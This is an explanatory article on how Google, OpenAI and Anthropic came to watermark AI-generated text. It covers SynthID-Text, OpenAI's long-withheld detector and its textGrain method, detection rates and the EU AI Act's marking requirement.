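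Google announced in May 2024 that it was extending SynthID, its family of watermarks, to text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) described the method in *Nature* that October. SynthID-Text repeats the contest between candidate tokens over several rounds. With three rounds, the software draws eight candidates, pairs them off and keeps the four winners. It then computes new values for each later round and repeats the process until one token is left. Each round adds some evidence of the watermark but leaves less randomness in the choice of token, so later rounds add less evidence. The researchers generally used 30 rounds.

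Much of the researchers' work concerned speed. Large services often use speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. The researchers developed two ways to combine this with a watermark, one that keeps the mark as detectable as possible and one that keeps the service fast. On an open model, the watermark's 30 rounds raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57 percent. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president at Google DeepMind, told Axios in *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) that a sophisticated method is "no use" if it can't work at the scale on which people use AI.

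Google then tested the watermark on Gemini users. It sent a random share of queries to a model with the watermark and an equal number to one without, and compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01 percent higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02 percent lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller experiment, raters compared answers to 3,000 questions with and without the watermark and found no significant difference in correctness, helpfulness or three other qualities. Google kept the watermark in Gemini.

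In the live test, the watermark did not noticeably spoil the answers. The test could not show how well the detector worked, which the researchers measured on open models, or whether people would leave Gemini if they thought someone might use the watermark to identify their text. Dathathri and colleagues also acknowledged that edits weaken the watermark and that a detector can't identify text from models that don't apply it.

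*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) later tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. In ordinary prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random seed. In code, detection was close to chance, and the watermark reduced correctness by three percentage points on one model and by too little to measure on the other.

### The detector OpenAI kept back

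Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed a text watermark in 2022 while working at OpenAI. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, he writes that this was, as far as he knows, the first such proposal for a language model, and that SynthID builds on it. Google used a scheme of the same type as a baseline for SynthID-Text. SynthID-Text was easier to detect when the model had few plausible words to choose from, but the difference was smaller when it had many.

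In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, based on internal documents and people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had an unreleased detector for ChatGPT text. According to a summary by The Decoder (2024), staff had debated the project for about two years, and the tool had been ready for about a year. Releasing it was reportedly "just a matter of pressing a button". The newsletter item *OpenAI’s unreleased ChatGPT detector* reports that the technique was 99.9 percent effective if ChatGPT had written enough new text.

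OpenAI had asked the public and its users about the idea in April 2023, and Willison (2024) quotes the *Journal*'s account of the results. People worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one. But 69 percent of ChatGPT users thought it would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. People at OpenAI also worried that users would find ways to remove the mark.

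OpenAI gave its public reasons that August, in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It said its watermark was highly accurate, even after some local rewording, but that people acting in bad faith could easily remove it. Even a low false positive rate would produce many false accusations across a large volume of text. The company also feared that a detector would stigmatise people who use AI as a writing aid, such as non-native English speakers.

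That last concern differs from the usual complaint about detectors, which is that classifiers based on style may mislabel a non-native speaker's own writing as machine-generated. A watermark detector can correctly find the mark in an essay that a student wrote herself and then asked ChatGPT to polish. A teacher who treats the result as proof of cheating would accuse her unfairly, and non-native speakers may be more likely to want help with polishing.

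OpenAI said it had put images and audio first because they were widely considered riskier than text. It had been adding signed metadata to its images since early 2024 to show where they came from, although taking a screenshot removes it. In the summer of 2023, Google and OpenAI had made voluntary commitments to the White House. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes a promise of "robust technical mechanisms", such as watermarking, to tell users when AI had generated content. The quoted wording doesn't single out text, so OpenAI could keep at least part of the promise by marking images.

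### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark the text, images, audio and video it produces in a form that machines can read and detect. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the EU market before that date until 2 December to comply, while newer ones had to mark their output from the first day (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*).

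By August, about 190 organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed a voluntary code of practice. The code accepts watermarking as one way to comply and commits signatories to providing detection. It does not require watermarks in code snippets or in outputs under 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), where detection is unreliable.

OpenAI announced its text watermark on 5 October. An update to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) states the reason plainly: "to comply with the EU AI Act". By December, the two companies marked the following:

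| Output | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Gemini's answers, since 2024 | ChatGPT's answers in the EU. Business customers anywhere can switch marking on for their own software |
| Images | SynthID | Signed metadata since 2024 and SynthID since May 2026 |
| Audio | SynthID | SynthID since July 2026 |
| Video | SynthID | None, because OpenAI has discontinued its video model |

Google had marked more than 10 billion items by mid-2026, according to the newsletter writer mvidmar. OpenAI uses Google's watermark for images and audio but developed its own for text, called textGrain. textGrain prepares several adjusted versions of the model's word probabilities, each favouring different words, which average out to the original. A secret key selects one version, and the model uses those probabilities to choose a word at random. OpenAI says this gives it more control over the balance between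 a detectable mark and varied answers to the same prompt. The two goals conflict because a stronger mark leaves less to chance. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes the method as setting an explicit budget for this trade-off.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80 percent of watermarked 200-token passages at a false positive rate of 1 percent, but 17 percent after a quarter of the words change. When OpenAI tested the EU's 24 official languages, detection ranged from 69 percent in Spanish to 42 percent in Romanian before engineers strengthened the weaker watermarks.

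### Whether the law made the difference

OpenAI began watermarking text in response to the law rather than to research. Google had shown by October 2024 that a watermark could run in a large chatbot without users noticing any loss of quality, but OpenAI waited another two years. It started two months after the legal requirement took effect, and only where the requirement applies. Anthropic acted at a similar time, announcing in August 2026 that every Claude model released after August 2 would carry a watermark based on SynthID-Text. The law changed much less for Google, which had already been marking Gemini's text for two years.

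The law still left the companies to decide how far to go. Anthropic marks all text from its new models and users can't turn the watermark off, while OpenAI leaves ChatGPT's answers outside the EU unmarked. The public can also make little use of the marks so far. Anyone can check an image or audio file with OpenAI's online tool, but the company offers its text detector only to approved research institutions. Anthropic has promised a detector that outsiders can use. On 2 December, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule* (Byrne, 2026) quoted Aaronson as "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools.

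### Commercial risk or honest doubt

OpenAI's survey is the best evidence that commercial risk held the watermark back. Nearly a third of users said they might use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not, so a company that acted alone could lose customers while teachers and readers got most of the benefit. Preventive innovations such as seat belts spread slowly because of a milder version of this problem, since their users at least protect themselves. A rule that requires every company to watermark its text removes much of the advantage a rival would gain by not doing so.

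People may not do what they say in a survey, but the reaction to Anthropic's announcement suggests the fear was reasonable. Nemecek and colleagues cite press reports of users cancelling their subscriptions in protest. A tool advertised as removing the watermark received more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Many of the objections were about code quality, and there is no public count of the cancellations.

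Later evidence has also supported OpenAI's doubts about how useful text watermarking is. Its figures from 2026 show that editing quickly weakens the watermark, so it works poorly against someone determined to hide the source. A detector is more likely to catch people who were careless or saw nothing wrong in what they did. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company has an interest in lenient rules, but Google had already made much the same point when it said that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet".

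Google knew about the same weaknesses and went ahead, so these doubts don't explain why the two companies acted differently. For images, OpenAI accepted a mark that people can remove by accident. It could also have run a small trial to test whether its worry about false accusations was justified. In May 2024 it invited research laboratories and journalism nonprofits to try its image detector, but it offered researchers nothing similar for text until 2026.

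Google probably also had less to lose. OpenAI was debating a tool that would have let teachers check essays, whereas Google watermarked Gemini's text without giving the public a way to detect the watermark. Students who used Gemini therefore had little reason to switch to another chatbot. Commercial risk seems to explain OpenAI's long delay better than its doubts do, although those doubts were sound enough that people inside the company could have opposed a release because of them alone.
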